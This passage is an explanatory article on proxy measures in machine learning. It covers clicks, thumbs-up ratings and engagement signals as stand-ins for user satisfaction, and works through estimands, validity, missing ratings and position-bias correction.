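# Proxy Measures in Machine Learning: What a Proxy Answers and What Its Users Want to Know

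## What a proxy measure is and why machine learning depends on them

A proxy measure is a quantity that people record in place of another that is harder to measure. Machine learning depends on proxy measures. Developers train a system to predict or increase some number and use a number to evaluate it, but they can seldom collect millions of measurements of what they care about.

In web search, for example, the search engine company wants to know whether people found what they needed, but its logs record only what they did: which results they clicked, how soon they came back, and whether they typed another query. Google told its search staff in December 2016, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." The company watched how people reacted to documents and took a positive reaction to mean that the document was good. (The US Department of Justice (2023) published the slides among the trial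 exhibits in *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, its antitrust case against the company.) In another internal presentation, from October 2017, Google staff described the ten links on a results page as an implicit question to the user, "Which result is best?", and the click as the answer.

A click is a poor measure of whether someone found what they needed. People can click and find nothing useful, or read an exchange rate off the results page and leave satisfied without clicking. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, named the second case "good abandonment" and tried to estimate how common it was. They took 3,600 Google queries from the United States, Japan and China that were not followed by a click or another query within 24 hours, and judged whether a results page could in principle have met the need behind each one. The share that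 could ranged from 19% for Japanese searches on PCs to 55% for American searches on phones. These figures are upper bounds, and they depend on the researchers' interpretation of the queries because the logs didn't record what people wanted. Searches without a click have since become the norm. The UCLA Anderson Review reports, from SparkToro's analysis of Similarweb traffic data, that as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a website.

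### The terms

The *target* is what the users of a proxy want to know. In search, for example, it is whether people got what they needed. Some targets are events, such as whether a patient is alive a year after treatment. Others are *constructs*, abstract properties such as satisfaction, health need or socioeconomic status, which people cannot observe and have to infer from things they can.

An *operationalisation* is the procedure that turns a construct into a number. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) analyse one of the simplest examples, the use of income to measure socioeconomic status. Let $s$ be a person's status, $i$ their income and $\hat{i}$ their recorded income. Using recorded income to measure status assumes that $s = i$ and that $\hat{i} = i$, and either assumption can fail without the other. The first fails for an artist with a large inheritance and a small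 income. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a rolling one-month window. Human Rights Watch found that a person paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Better bookkeeping would have fixed the Universal Credit error, but the artist's status needs a different measure.

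A *primary measure* is the most direct available measurement of the target, such as an expert's review of a case or a patient's condition after 60 days. It may not measure the target itself. *Brain Topography Adaptive Network for Satisfaction Modeling in Interactive Information Access System* (2022) describes clicks and reading time as indirect probes of a searcher's satisfaction, and estimates satisfaction from brain signals instead. Brain signals may well be closer to satisfaction than clicks are, but they are still indirect evidence that someone has to interpret.

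*Validity* is how far evidence and theory support reading a number as a measure of its target for a given use. This wording follows the American standards for psychological and educational testing, quoted in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024). Validity comes in degrees and belongs to a particular reading of a number in a particular population, not to the number itself. The paper's example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a 36-item test of social cognition. Researchers routinely compare total scores across populations, although the items relate to one another differently in different ethnic and linguistic groups, even within one country.

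### Why not measure the target itself

Usually because the target is slow to appear, costly to label, or not observable at all.

Graduation rates take years to measure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial of data-driven student advising at Georgia State University, which found a gain of 7 percentage points in graduation rates. A university that wants to adjust its advising next term needs a measure that is available sooner, such as first-year grades.

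A trained person can judge whether a page answers a search query, but Google handled a billion queries a day, according to its 2016 slides. If each query took a minute to judge, one day's queries would keep about two million people busy for an eight-hour shift.

A later direct measurement can solve both problems. The university can wait for the graduation figures, the company can pay for expert judgements on at least a sample, and each can then check its proxy against the results. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the same situation in hiring. A worker's score on a block test may predict something the employer cares about, even though the employer does not care whether the worker can manipulate blocks. The score's correlation with later performance shows how well it predicts.

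Later measurements can't solve the third problem, because each is only another indicator. Cronbach and Meehl point out that hours since the last meal are easy to record, but a theorist who defines "hunger" as a need of the body's tissues won't accept them as equivalent to hunger, because they leave out how much energy the animal has spent. Expert ratings may not help either. If a psychologist checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, the psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid after watching him straighten a desk blotter, which is no better a sample of rigidity than the test was.

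A proxy can turn out to be better than the standard first used to check it, as the thermometer did. People first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. It then proved more regular than touch (samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading), kinetic theory explained why, and touch lost its place as the standard. But the thermometer had a strong physical theory behind it, and nothing comparable exists for user satisfaction.

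### Four jobs for one number

A proxy can have four uses in machine learning, each of which depends on a different assumption. The same measurements often have several of these uses at once. For example, search researchers were already using clicks both to train ranking systems and to compare them when Li and colleagues wrote in 2009.

| Job | What people do with the number | Clicks in that job | What has to hold |
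|---|---|---|---|
| Training label | Fit a model to predict it | A ranking model learns which results people click | Among the cases the model must tell apart, more of the proxy goes with more of the target |
| Evaluation score | Compare systems by it | Engineers count clicks on two versions of the results page | A gap in scores reflects a gap in the target |
| Variable in a study | Relate it to something else | An economist uses clicks to ask whether older people find what they need | The proxy's errors are unrelated to the other variable, here age |
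| Objective | Change the system to raise it | A team reworks titles and layout until clicks go up | The tie between proxy and target survives the changes |

An experiment on Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of many results pages, shows how a proxy can work in the first job and fail in the second. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 people in the United States install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up for one randomly chosen group, while a control group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered a summary, the control group made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, against 0.61 in the group without summaries. The control group made no such click on 72% of these searches, against 54% in the other group. An engineer who scored the two designs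 by clicks would have chosen the page without summaries. Yet afterward, both groups gave almost identical ratings, about 4 out of 5, for satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information.

A little algebra shows why the same clicks might still be good enough for ranking. Suppose the chance that a person clicks result $r$ on page design $d$ is $a_d + b\,q_r$, where $q_r$ is how well the result serves them, $b$ is positive, and $a_d$ is a general readiness to click that depends on the design. For two results on the same page the difference is $b(q_1 - q_2)$. The design term drops out, and the more useful result draws more clicks. Compare the average result on two designs, and the difference is $(a_1 - a_2) + b(\bar{q}_1 - \bar{q}_2)$, where $\bar{q}$ is average usefulness. A summary that answers the question lowers $a$, and the click count falls even if people are served just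 as well. (Real clicks also depend on where on the page a result stands, so ranking has troubles of its own.)

The survey is a proxy too. Participants answered it once, about all their searches, and only about 42% of searches called up a summary, so it could have missed small gains on single queries. But the experiment had a third group, whose searches the extension sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational interface. Over all searches, clicks per search were 0.64 without summaries, 0.52 with them and 0.36 in AI Mode. Satisfaction was the same with and without summaries and clearly lower in AI Mode, at roughly 3 out of 5. Many people dropped out of the AI Mode group, so it is weak evidence about causes. Still, both groups clicked less than the group without summaries, but only the AI Mode group was less satisfied, and the click counts alone could not have shown that difference.

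The third job in the table also fails on the same data. Hiding the summaries added about 0.18 clicks per search for younger participants and 0.32 for those above the median age of 37. This shows only that the summaries reduced clicks more among older participants, but an economist who treated clicks as success would conclude that the summaries harm older people most.

### Where the idea comes from

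Psychologists worked out the theory first. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association was trying to decide what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. The existing checks all required either an outcome that everyone accepted as the standard or an agreed body of material for the test to sample. Clinical psychologists often had neither. The committee proposed construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl, both involved in its work, set out in full in 1955. Under this approach, when no single criterion will do, the tester defends an interpretation of the score by showing that a pattern of evidence fits it but not its rivals. Medical researchers met a similar problem in drug trials, where a surrogate endpoint such as blood pressure stands in for an outcome such as stroke.

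Jacobs and Wallach applied psychologists' measurement methods to computing. They argue that many computational systems are supposed to measure something unobservable, called a construct, and that representing it with a number requires assumptions. Computer scientists tend to treat the number as if it were the construct, so the assumptions go untested and differences between the two lead to harm. Their cases include programmes that picked patients for extra care by predicted cost, although cost depends on access to care as well as on need, and COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants whose makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) adds that if an employer measures employees' quality by their past salary, existing pay gaps by sex and race become differences in "quality".

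The standard test in machine learning, accuracy on cases the model has not seen, compares predictions with recorded labels. A model could predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about crime, since police arrest some innocent people and miss many offences. No amount of held-out data would reveal this error, because its labels also record arrests.

Jacobs and Wallach work backwards from well-known cases that reporters and other researchers had already exposed. This shows that the framework can locate a fault and makes it plausible that someone could have seen it coming, but it doesn't show how many harms come from mismatched measures compared with, say, thin data about some groups. They also acknowledge that better measurement would not have settled the dispute over COMPAS, because the two sides held different views of what fairness is. Critics objected that the tool wrongly scored Black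 defendants as high risk more often than white ones, while its makers replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both. The paper's vocabulary has still caught on. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, uses it to teach constructs and measurement models.

### The other meaning of "proxy"

Writing on discrimination often uses "proxy" in a different sense, to mean a model input that carries information about race or sex. If a lender leaves race out of its model but keeps the applicant's postcode, the postcode still indicates race where neighbourhoods are segregated. An auditor of the lender hopes to find no correlation between postcode and race, whereas someone choosing a measure of health need wants it to follow need as closely as possible. The two kinds of proxy also need different remedies, since deleting postcode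 from the inputs does not correct a training label that understates how ill some patients are.

The meanings overlap in one case. An auditor who wants to compare a system's errors across racial groups, but has no record of anyone's race, may try to infer it from other data. Race is then the target and the inferred race is a proxy in the measurement sense, so the usual questions about validity apply. Jacobs and Wallach prefer that people report their own race or gender, and they expect even careful inference to cause harm.

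## How to write down the question a proxy answers

Using a proxy involves two questions. The *literal question* is the one that the recorded number answers without further assumptions. The *intended question* is the one about the target that the proxy's users want answered. Writing both in the same form shows where they differ and what would have to be true for the answer to the literal question to also answer the intended one.

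In this invented example, a company's help chatbot held 10,000 conversations with customers in March. Customers could press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button at the end of each conversation. They rated 400 conversations and gave 340 of them a thumbs-up, so the company's dashboard shows 85%. The company wants to know how often the chatbot solves people's problems.

In statistics, an *estimand* is the exact quantity that someone sets out to estimate. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that researchers should state the estimand of every quantitative study precisely and without reference to a statistical model. They separate the theoretical estimand, which is what the researchers care about, from the empirical estimand, which observable data could supply, and ask researchers to state the assumptions that connect the two. The answer to a proxy's intended question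 is the theoretical estimand, and the answer to its literal question is something the company can already compute.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Trace the number back to the event that produced it.
2. Write the literal question as one sentence that names the unit, the population, the recorded event, the conditions, the period and the comparison.
3. Write the intended question in the same form.
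4. List the differences. For each one, state the assumption that would close it and what would test that assumption.
5. Reword the claim, change the proxy, correct it or drop it.

Test developers have a similar routine. In the version proposed by the psychometrician Michael Kane, which Anglin (2025) summarises in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, they state how they mean to interpret a score, identify the assumptions the interpretation needs, gather evidence on them, examine the weakest ones, and revise the interpretation if they fail. Anglin thinks this can be more thorough than working through a checklist of known problems, but finds the checklist more practical. Naming the same six things in both sentences works like a short checklist. It can miss assumptions, but it makes the most common omissions easy to spot.

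### Tracing the number to an event

Several steps usually lie between what a person did and the figure on a dashboard. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026), a preprint about inferring employees' states of mind from emails, chat logs and device records, describes four gaps along the way:

- The *recording gap* lies between behaviour and the record of it. An email server stores messages but has no trace of the conversation in the corridor that made a message unnecessary.
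- The *representation gap* lies between the record and the form in which a model receives it. Someone has to decide how to turn text into numbers and which messages to group together.
- The *proxy-label gap* lies between the construct and the label used to train a model. A model trained on an engagement questionnaire learns to predict questionnaire scores.
- The *interpretation gap* lies between the model's output and what people then say about the employee.

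High accuracy doesn't close these gaps, as with the model that predicts arrests perfectly. The preprint's example is an employee who is slow to reply. The cause could be low motivation, but it could also be a heavy workload, deliberate concentration, illness, a different time zone or a broken notification system. The preprint is useful as a list of places to look for gaps, but its argument is conceptual and has no data, so we can't tell from it how large each gap tends to be.

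The chatbot's dashboard uses no trained model, so it has no proxy-label gap, but it has the other three. A customer who closes the window leaves no rating. The dashboard then drops every unrated conversation before it computes a percentage. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), writing about automated analysis in general in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, warn that software changes the population under study when it discards incomplete records, and that nobody may notice. Finally, a manager reads "85%" as the share of problems solved.

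It helps to write the record as a chain of events that must all occur before it appears. If the events are $E_1, \dots, E_k$, the probability of a record is

$$P(E_1)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1)\cdots P(E_k \mid E_1, \dots, E_{k-1}).$$

For a thumbs-up, the customer has to stay long enough to see the buttons ($V$), press one of them ($R$), and choose the thumbs-up ($U$). Suppose that customers saw the buttons in 5,000 of the 10,000 conversations. Then

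$$P(V)\,P(R \mid V)\,P(U \mid V, R) = 0.50 \times 0.08 \times 0.85 = 0.034,$$

which matches the 340 thumbs-ups in 10,000 conversations. Each factor has to be conditional on the earlier events. Customers rated 8% of the conversations in which they saw the buttons, but only 4% of all conversations, and anyone who put 4% into the product would count the missing customers twice.

The dashboard shows only the last factor, and none of the three is the probability that the chatbot solved the problem. Solving the problem could raise or lower each of them. For example, a satisfied customer may leave before the buttons appear, and an angry one may stay to complain.

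The chain also shows what else can change the count. If the company displayed the buttons earlier and customers saw them in 8,000 conversations, the same rates would produce 544 thumbs-ups, a rise of 60%, with no increase in solved problems. The placement of the buttons is a *nuisance factor*, something other than the target that changes the proxy. A search result's position on the page is a nuisance factor for clicks.

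### Writing both questions in the same form

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for evaluations: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. Its example is the prevalence of stereotyping in a search chatbot's responses during typical use. All four parts need a definition. The choice of instance matters because an annotator who sees only the system's response may label it differently from one who also sees what the user asked. The sentences below also state the conditions, period and comparison, which are easy to leave out.

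For the chatbot, the literal question is *Among the March conversations that customers rated with the buttons at the end, what share got a thumbs-up?* The answer is exactly 85%.

The intended question might be: *Among all the problems that customers brought to the chatbot in March, in ordinary use, what share had it solved a week later, rather than left unsolved?*

The intended question still contains the word "solved", which needs a definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science that can help define it. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term. The *systematised concept* narrows this to an explicit definition tied to things people can observe. The *instrument* is the procedure that applies the definition, such as a set of instructions for annotators, and the results are the *measurements*.

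For the chatbot, the background concept is everything a person could mean by a solved problem. A systematised concept might be that the customer did what they came to do and did not need to contact the company about it again within a week. The instrument could be a follow-up email with a fixed question. The thumbs buttons were an instrument without a systematised concept. Wallach and colleagues think this is typical of machine learning, where people tend to go straight from a background concept to an instrument.

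Separating the definition from the instrument lets people dispute each one on its own. Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans a social group. They define it through patterns of language, such as comparing the group to animals or to a disease, and count the patterns in each output. A critic might object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", which is a dispute about the definition and one that disabled people are well placed to join. An auditor might instead find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total, which is a problem with the instrument, and fixing it would not resolve the critic's objection.

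A good definition can be long. Anglin describes a project that trained a model to detect "authentic" questions in classrooms, meaning questions whose answers the teacher does not presuppose. The instructions for the human labellers are 74 pages long and include rulings on ambiguous cases such as "What else?"

### The kinds of difference

Most differences between a literal and an intended question are of six kinds. A single proxy can have several at once.

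**Which questions the score covers.** People can use a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, to answer two questions: how well the model does on that set, or how well it would do on the larger pool of similar questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of the larger pool. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on questions of that type. Using the score to estimate generalized accuracy assumes that the benchmark resembles a random draw from the larger pool, and new questions written to the same specification would test that assumption.

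**What event is recorded.** *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reanalyses public records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In one collection, AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when experts label which attempts succeeded, but GPT-4o ranks first when a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, does the labelling. "An expert judged that the agent succeeded" and "a model judged that the agent succeeded" are different events. Labelling the same attempts both ways, as AgentRewardBench does, tests whether the difference matters.

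**Under what conditions.** Companies often hire people to provoke a system into bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a sample gathered this way would vastly overestimate how often ordinary users encounter stereotyping. It is still the right sample for a team that wants to build defences. Wallach and colleagues note that, before a launch, a developer can't simply replay users' messages from an older system, because what people type depends on the system's previous reply.

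The question a proxy answers depends on how cases are combined. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from several code repositories, Huang compares two leading agents with success rates of 0.792 and 0.788 (396 and 394 solved tasks). These rates weight every task equally, so a repository with more tasks counts for more. Someone who wants every repository to count equally has a different estimand, and the agents' order could change.

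Suppose agent A beats agent B by 10 points on one repository and loses by 15 points on another. If 70% of the tasks come from the first repository, A leads by $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 15 = 2.5$ points. With equal weights, A trails by 2.5 points. The lead disappears when the first repository's share falls by 10 percentage points, to 60%. Huang proposes calculating the smallest such shift for any pair of agents, to show how much the result depends on the mix of tasks.

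Chance mattered more than weighting on this leaderboard. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten agents and required a gap of at least 2 points. Thirty-nine pairs were too close to call, five had a stable winner, and only one had a conclusion that depended on the weights. With stricter intervals that account for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

The question should state the period the proxy covers. Students often leave college and come back, so it is hard to say when someone has dropped out. Anglin cites a team that predicted graduation instead, defined as earning any college credential within six years. Using this proxy for eventual graduation assumes that few students finish later. Records of older cohorts can test this assumption, and the team justified the cutoff with national data on how long degrees take.

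**Whether the user wants a level or an effect.** A student's risk of dropping out is a level. The amount by which extra tutoring would reduce that risk is an effect. It compares two outcomes for the same student, $Y(1)$ with tutoring and $Y(0)$ without it, which can never both be observed. Sosa and Betancourt note that an AI system asked who should receive a treatment may recommend the people at highest risk, even though others might benefit more. Liu and colleagues cite Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which predicts which students are at risk. An observational study found that the system had weak or no effects on how students did.

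A question about an effect needs more detail than a question about a level. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a complete estimand names the population, the treatment, the comparison, the outcome, and any variables the analysis conditions on. The treatment could be offering a tool or using it, and the two can have different effects. Suppose a firm offers its staff an AI tool that saves each user two hours a week, but only half the staff use it. Using the tool saves two hours a week, while offering it saves an average of one hour per employee. The guidelines recommend that researchers choose between such effects before they collect data, because otherwise they can pick whichever looks better afterward.

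### The chatbot's 85%

Back at the chatbot company, the fourth step produces this list:

| Difference | Assumption that would close it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers rated 400 of 10,000 conversations | The other 9,600 would have earned a thumbs-up just as often | Ask a random sample of the customers who did not rate |
| A thumbs-up is not a solved problem | Customers press thumbs-up when the chatbot solved their problem, and only then | Compare ratings with what customers say they managed to do |
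| Customers rate at once, but the company cares about a week later | Solved problems stay solved | See how many customers who gave a thumbs-up contact the company again |
| One problem can take several conversations | Each problem takes one conversation | Link conversations by customer and topic |

The difference in who is counted is easy to work out. Let $Y = 1$ if a conversation would earn a thumbs-up, and $R = 1$ if the customer rated it. Sosa and Betancourt use the law of total probability to split an incompletely observed outcome into two parts:

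$$P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 \mid R=1)\,P(R=1) + P(Y=1 \mid R=0)\,P(R=0).$$

With the company's numbers, this is $0.85 \times 0.04 + q \times 0.96$, where $q$ is the unknown share of thumbs-ups among the unrated conversations. The total ranges from 3.4% if $q$ is 0 to 99.4% if $q$ is 1. This range is 96 points wide because 96% of the conversations have no rating, and the data can't narrow it without an assumption about those conversations.

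Anyone who reads 85% as the figure for all conversations is assuming that $q$ is also 85%. The assumption fails if people who liked the conversation are more or less likely to rate it than people who disliked it. If they are three times as likely to rate it, only about 65% of all conversations would earn a thumbs-up. If people who disliked it are three times as likely to rate it, the figure is about 94%. Both cases would produce the same 340 thumbs-ups and 60 thumbs-downs.

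The usual margin of error doesn't cover this. For 400 ratings it is about 3.5 percentage points either way, but it accounts only for random variation in who rated, and it assumes those customers were a random sample of everyone. With ten times as many conversations and the same share rated, the margin would shrink to about 1.1 points, but the range would still be 3.4% to 99.4%.

Sosa and Betancourt prove a general version of this. Suppose that in one world every customer who did not rate would have pressed thumbs-up, and in another none of them would. The company's records are the same in both worlds, so any estimate based on them behaves the same way in both. The estimate cannot converge to 99.4% in the first world and 3.4% in the second, however much data the company collects and whatever model it uses. To do so, it would have to be close to each of two separate numbers with a probability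 approaching 1, and the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

This range applies only to thumbs-ups. Customers may give a thumbs-up to a confident answer that turns out to be wrong, or a thumbs-down to a correct explanation of a policy they dislike. Without an assumption that links ratings to solved problems, the share solved could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, even among the 400 rated conversations.

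### Choosing what to do and what to claim

Sosa and Betancourt list five options for when the data can't determine the target: using a new design, making stronger assumptions, bringing in outside evidence, choosing a different target, or reporting the whole range. These are fairly similar to the choices in the fifth step.

Rewording takes the least work, and it is enough when the question the proxy literally answers is already useful. If the company wants to find faults in its chatbot, it can read the 60 conversations that got a thumbs-down without assuming anything about the other customers. If it wants to report how many problems the chatbot solves, it could change the proxy, for example by emailing a random sample of customers after a week to ask whether they still have the problem. It could also keep the buttons and use the sample to correct the figure statistically. Dropping the proxy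 makes sense if the company can't test the assumptions that matter, or if the follow-up survey is cheap enough to replace it.

"Our chatbot solves 85% of customers' problems" is a bad wording of the result because it extends a figure about 400 conversations to all customers and treats a button press as proof of a solved problem. Sosa and Betancourt call this *target substitution*, which means answering a question that is easier to compute and presenting the result as the answer to the hard one.

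A good wording is: "In March, customers rated 400 of the chatbot's 10,000 conversations, and 340 of those ratings (85%) were thumbs-ups. We don't know how customers would have rated the rest, or how many problems the chatbot solved." The company could also make a conditional claim: "If the customers who rated were typical, about 85% of all conversations would have received a thumbs-up." The condition should be in the same sentence as the number, because people copy numbers from dashboards and slides without the footnotes.

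The word "solves" also suggests that the chatbot caused the problem to go away. Some customers would have found the answer on the company's help pages without it. To measure the chatbot's effect, the company would have to send a random sample of customers to the help pages alone and compare how many in each group still had the problem a week later.

### When people disagree about the construct

One objection to this procedure is that many constructs have no single intended question to write down. People disagree about what fairness, reasoning and stereotypes are, and writing a six-part sentence won't resolve that disagreement.

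The disagreement can be practical as well as philosophical. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring how much of its training data a model reproduces. People who worry about privacy and copyright disagree about whether to count everything the model might reproduce in any use, or only what an adversary could extract efficiently. They also have to decide whether a match must be 30 or 50 tokens (short pieces of text) long to count.

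The chatbot has the same problem. Suppose that in 1,500 of the 10,000 conversations, the chatbot correctly told customers who wanted a refund that they weren't entitled to one. The company may count these problems as solved, though the customers probably won't. The two definitions of "solved" give results 15 percentage points apart, and more accurate measurement won't reduce that difference.

The company can still use the procedure to check whether the disagreement affects a particular decision. It can write one intended question for each definition and answer both. Suppose it plans to hire more support staff if the chatbot solves fewer than 60% of problems. If the answers are 80% and 65%, it wouldn't hire under either definition, so it can leave the disagreement unresolved. If they are 70% and 55%, it would hire under only one definition, so it first has to decide what it owes a customer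 whose refund it refuses.

If the definition isn't written down, someone has to settle the dispute later. Wallach and colleagues discuss StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both relied on crowdworkers who had only broad definitions and so had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation can be a stereotype. The scores therefore mix different answers to that question, and nobody can separate them afterward.

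The objection is stronger when people can choose a definition after seeing the results. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, point out that AI has made it easy to produce many measures of the same broad concept, and that these can lead to different conclusions. They want researchers to choose among them using theory, knowledge of the field and explicit tests. A measure of trust, for example, should capture the kind of trust the study is about and shouldn't just follow income. But such tests can only rule out poor measures of a given definition, and two rival definitions may each have a good measure. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their template doesn't help people decide what to measure. If the dispute remains, the company can at least fix its definitions before it sees the scores and publish a separate figure for each.

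## Clicks, watch time and other engagement signals

A click shows only that a person, shown an item in a particular place, chose to open it. People who use click counts usually want to know something else, such as which item is most useful. The person may never have looked at the better item, or may have opened the worse one and regretted it. Engineers have a good correction for the first problem. The second is harder, and most alternatives to clicks are attempts to deal with it.

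### Correcting clicks for position

People look at the top of a results page more than the bottom, so a mediocre result in first place can collect more clicks than a good one in fifth. The usual correction starts from the *examination model*, which splits a click into two events: the person looks at the result, and then chooses it. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) writes the model as

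$$P(C=1 \mid q,d,k) = P(E=1 \mid k)\,P(R=1 \mid q,d),$$

where $C$ is a click, $E$ is looking at the result, $R$ is judging that result $d$ suits query $q$, and $k$ is the position on the page. If $p_k$ is the chance that people look at position $k$, and $r$ is the chance that they choose the result once they see it, the click rate is $p_k r$. Dividing the click rate by $p_k$ therefore gives $r$.

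Suppose one result gets clicks 9% of the time at a position people look at 90% of the time, and another gets clicks 6% of the time at a position people look at 30% of the time. The choice rates are $0.09/0.90 = 10\%$ and $0.06/0.30 = 20\%$. The second result gets fewer clicks but is twice as attractive to the people who see it.

To train a ranking system on this basis, engineers give each click a weight of $1/p_k$. If both results appeared 1,000 times, the first result's 90 clicks count as 100 and the second's 60 clicks count as 200. The weighted count is correct on average because its expected value per appearance is $p_k r \times 1/p_k = r$. The calculation uses only the clicks, which is convenient because, as *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) points out, nobody knows whether a result without a click was unseen, irrelevant or both.

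The company still has to find out how often people look at each position. It can show the same result in different positions and compare the click rates. If the result gets clicks 12% of the time in first place and 4% in third, people look at third place a third as often as first, since the result is equally attractive in both. These ratios are enough for ranking, because multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the order unchanged. The company can get them by shuffling results at random, but some users then see worse rankings. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation* instead uses click logs from several existing ranking systems.

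Reweighting fails if people never look at some position, because results there get no clicks to reweight. It also fails if the estimates of $p_k$ are wrong. In the example above, the second result has the higher choice rate only if people look at its position less than 60% of the time. Large weights also increase random error. With 1,000 appearances each, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for the first result's choice rate and 2.5 points for the second's.

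The model itself may also be wrong, because it assumes that whether people look at a result depends only on its position. In the rival *cascade model*, people read down from the top and may stop when they find what they want, so a good first result makes them less likely to see the third. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) notes that the true model behind a click log is unknown, so engineers have to assume one.

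Even a perfect correction estimates only how attractive a result looks to people who see it. Training on reweighted clicks provably produces the same system as training on true relevance labels, but this holds only if people click a result when they see it and it is relevant. On a results page they see only a title and a short extract. A misleading title can therefore raise $r$ as much as a good page does, and publishers ranked by clicks have a reason to write one.

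### Searches without a click

Users may also click nothing because they found what they needed on the results page, which is called good abandonment. AI answers give them more chances to do so.

The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked a standard result in 8% of searches with an AI Overview and 15% of those without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also found that people more often ended their browsing session after a page with a summary. These comparisons are between different searches, and the questions that trigger a summary might get fewer clicks anyway. But Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment also found a large difference, so the summaries probably cause much of it.

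Finding out whether people got what they needed is harder. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people spent on a task. When the model was correct, people using these tools were about as accurate as people using traditional search. This supports reading some missing clicks as time saved. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Frommholz (2026) had 30 people use an academic search engine with and without AI summaries. With the summaries, they clicked slightly less and tended to be more satisfied, but the difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant.

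The condition "when the model was correct" matters because someone who believes a wrong answer leaves without clicking and may report being satisfied. *The Rise of AI Search* also cites a large experiment in which adding references to AI answers made people trust them more, even when the references were wrong or invented. To detect such mistaken beliefs, a researcher has to set tasks with known answers and check what people concluded.

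### A click-through rate is a ratio

A click-through rate is the number of clicks on an item divided by its *impressions*, the number of times it appeared on someone's screen, so the rate can rise because people click more or because the item appears less often.

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 34-day test at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, in which about 58,000 subscribers saw one of two versions of the mobile front page. The old version ranked most articles by popularity, recency and past click rate. In the new version, 20% of the ranking score came from a prediction of each reader's interests.

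| | Old ranking | Personalised ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions per reader | 22.46 | 19.83 | −11.70% |
| Clicks per reader | 11.79 | 11.92 | +1.17% |
| Click-through rate, daily average | 0.525 | 0.601 | +14.48% |

Even if clicks per reader hadn't changed, the fall in impressions would have raised the rate by about 13%, since $1/0.883 \approx 1.133$. Most of the gain in the rate came from readers scrolling less.

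Holzleitner and colleagues interpret this as readers needing less effort to find the same amount to read. That is plausible, because readers opened slightly more articles and spent about as long on each as before. But the click-through rate would also have risen if readers had become bored and stopped scrolling sooner, as long as clicks fell less than impressions. They also treat the result as a sign of subscriber loyalty, although the test didn't measure cancellations and the analysis left out subscribers who never clicked. The rates are unusually high partly because the analysis excluded articles that nobody clicked.

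A click-through rate for one part of a page can also mislead. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which a new method raised the rate on Google News's recommended articles by 30%. The rate for the whole homepage didn't rise, so readers were apparently clicking less on other parts of the page. They did visit the site 14% more often, which may be a better sign that they liked the change.

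### What people do after the click

Websites and apps record many other actions, which can also have several meanings. The examples below come from *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) and *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

| Signal | What people hope it means | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Long watch time | The person enjoyed the video | A long video, a patient viewer, temptation |
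| Reply | The post was worth discussing | Anger |
| Favourite | The person liked the post | Bookmarking it, or ending a conversation |
| Return the next day | The service is worth using | Habit, or no good alternative |

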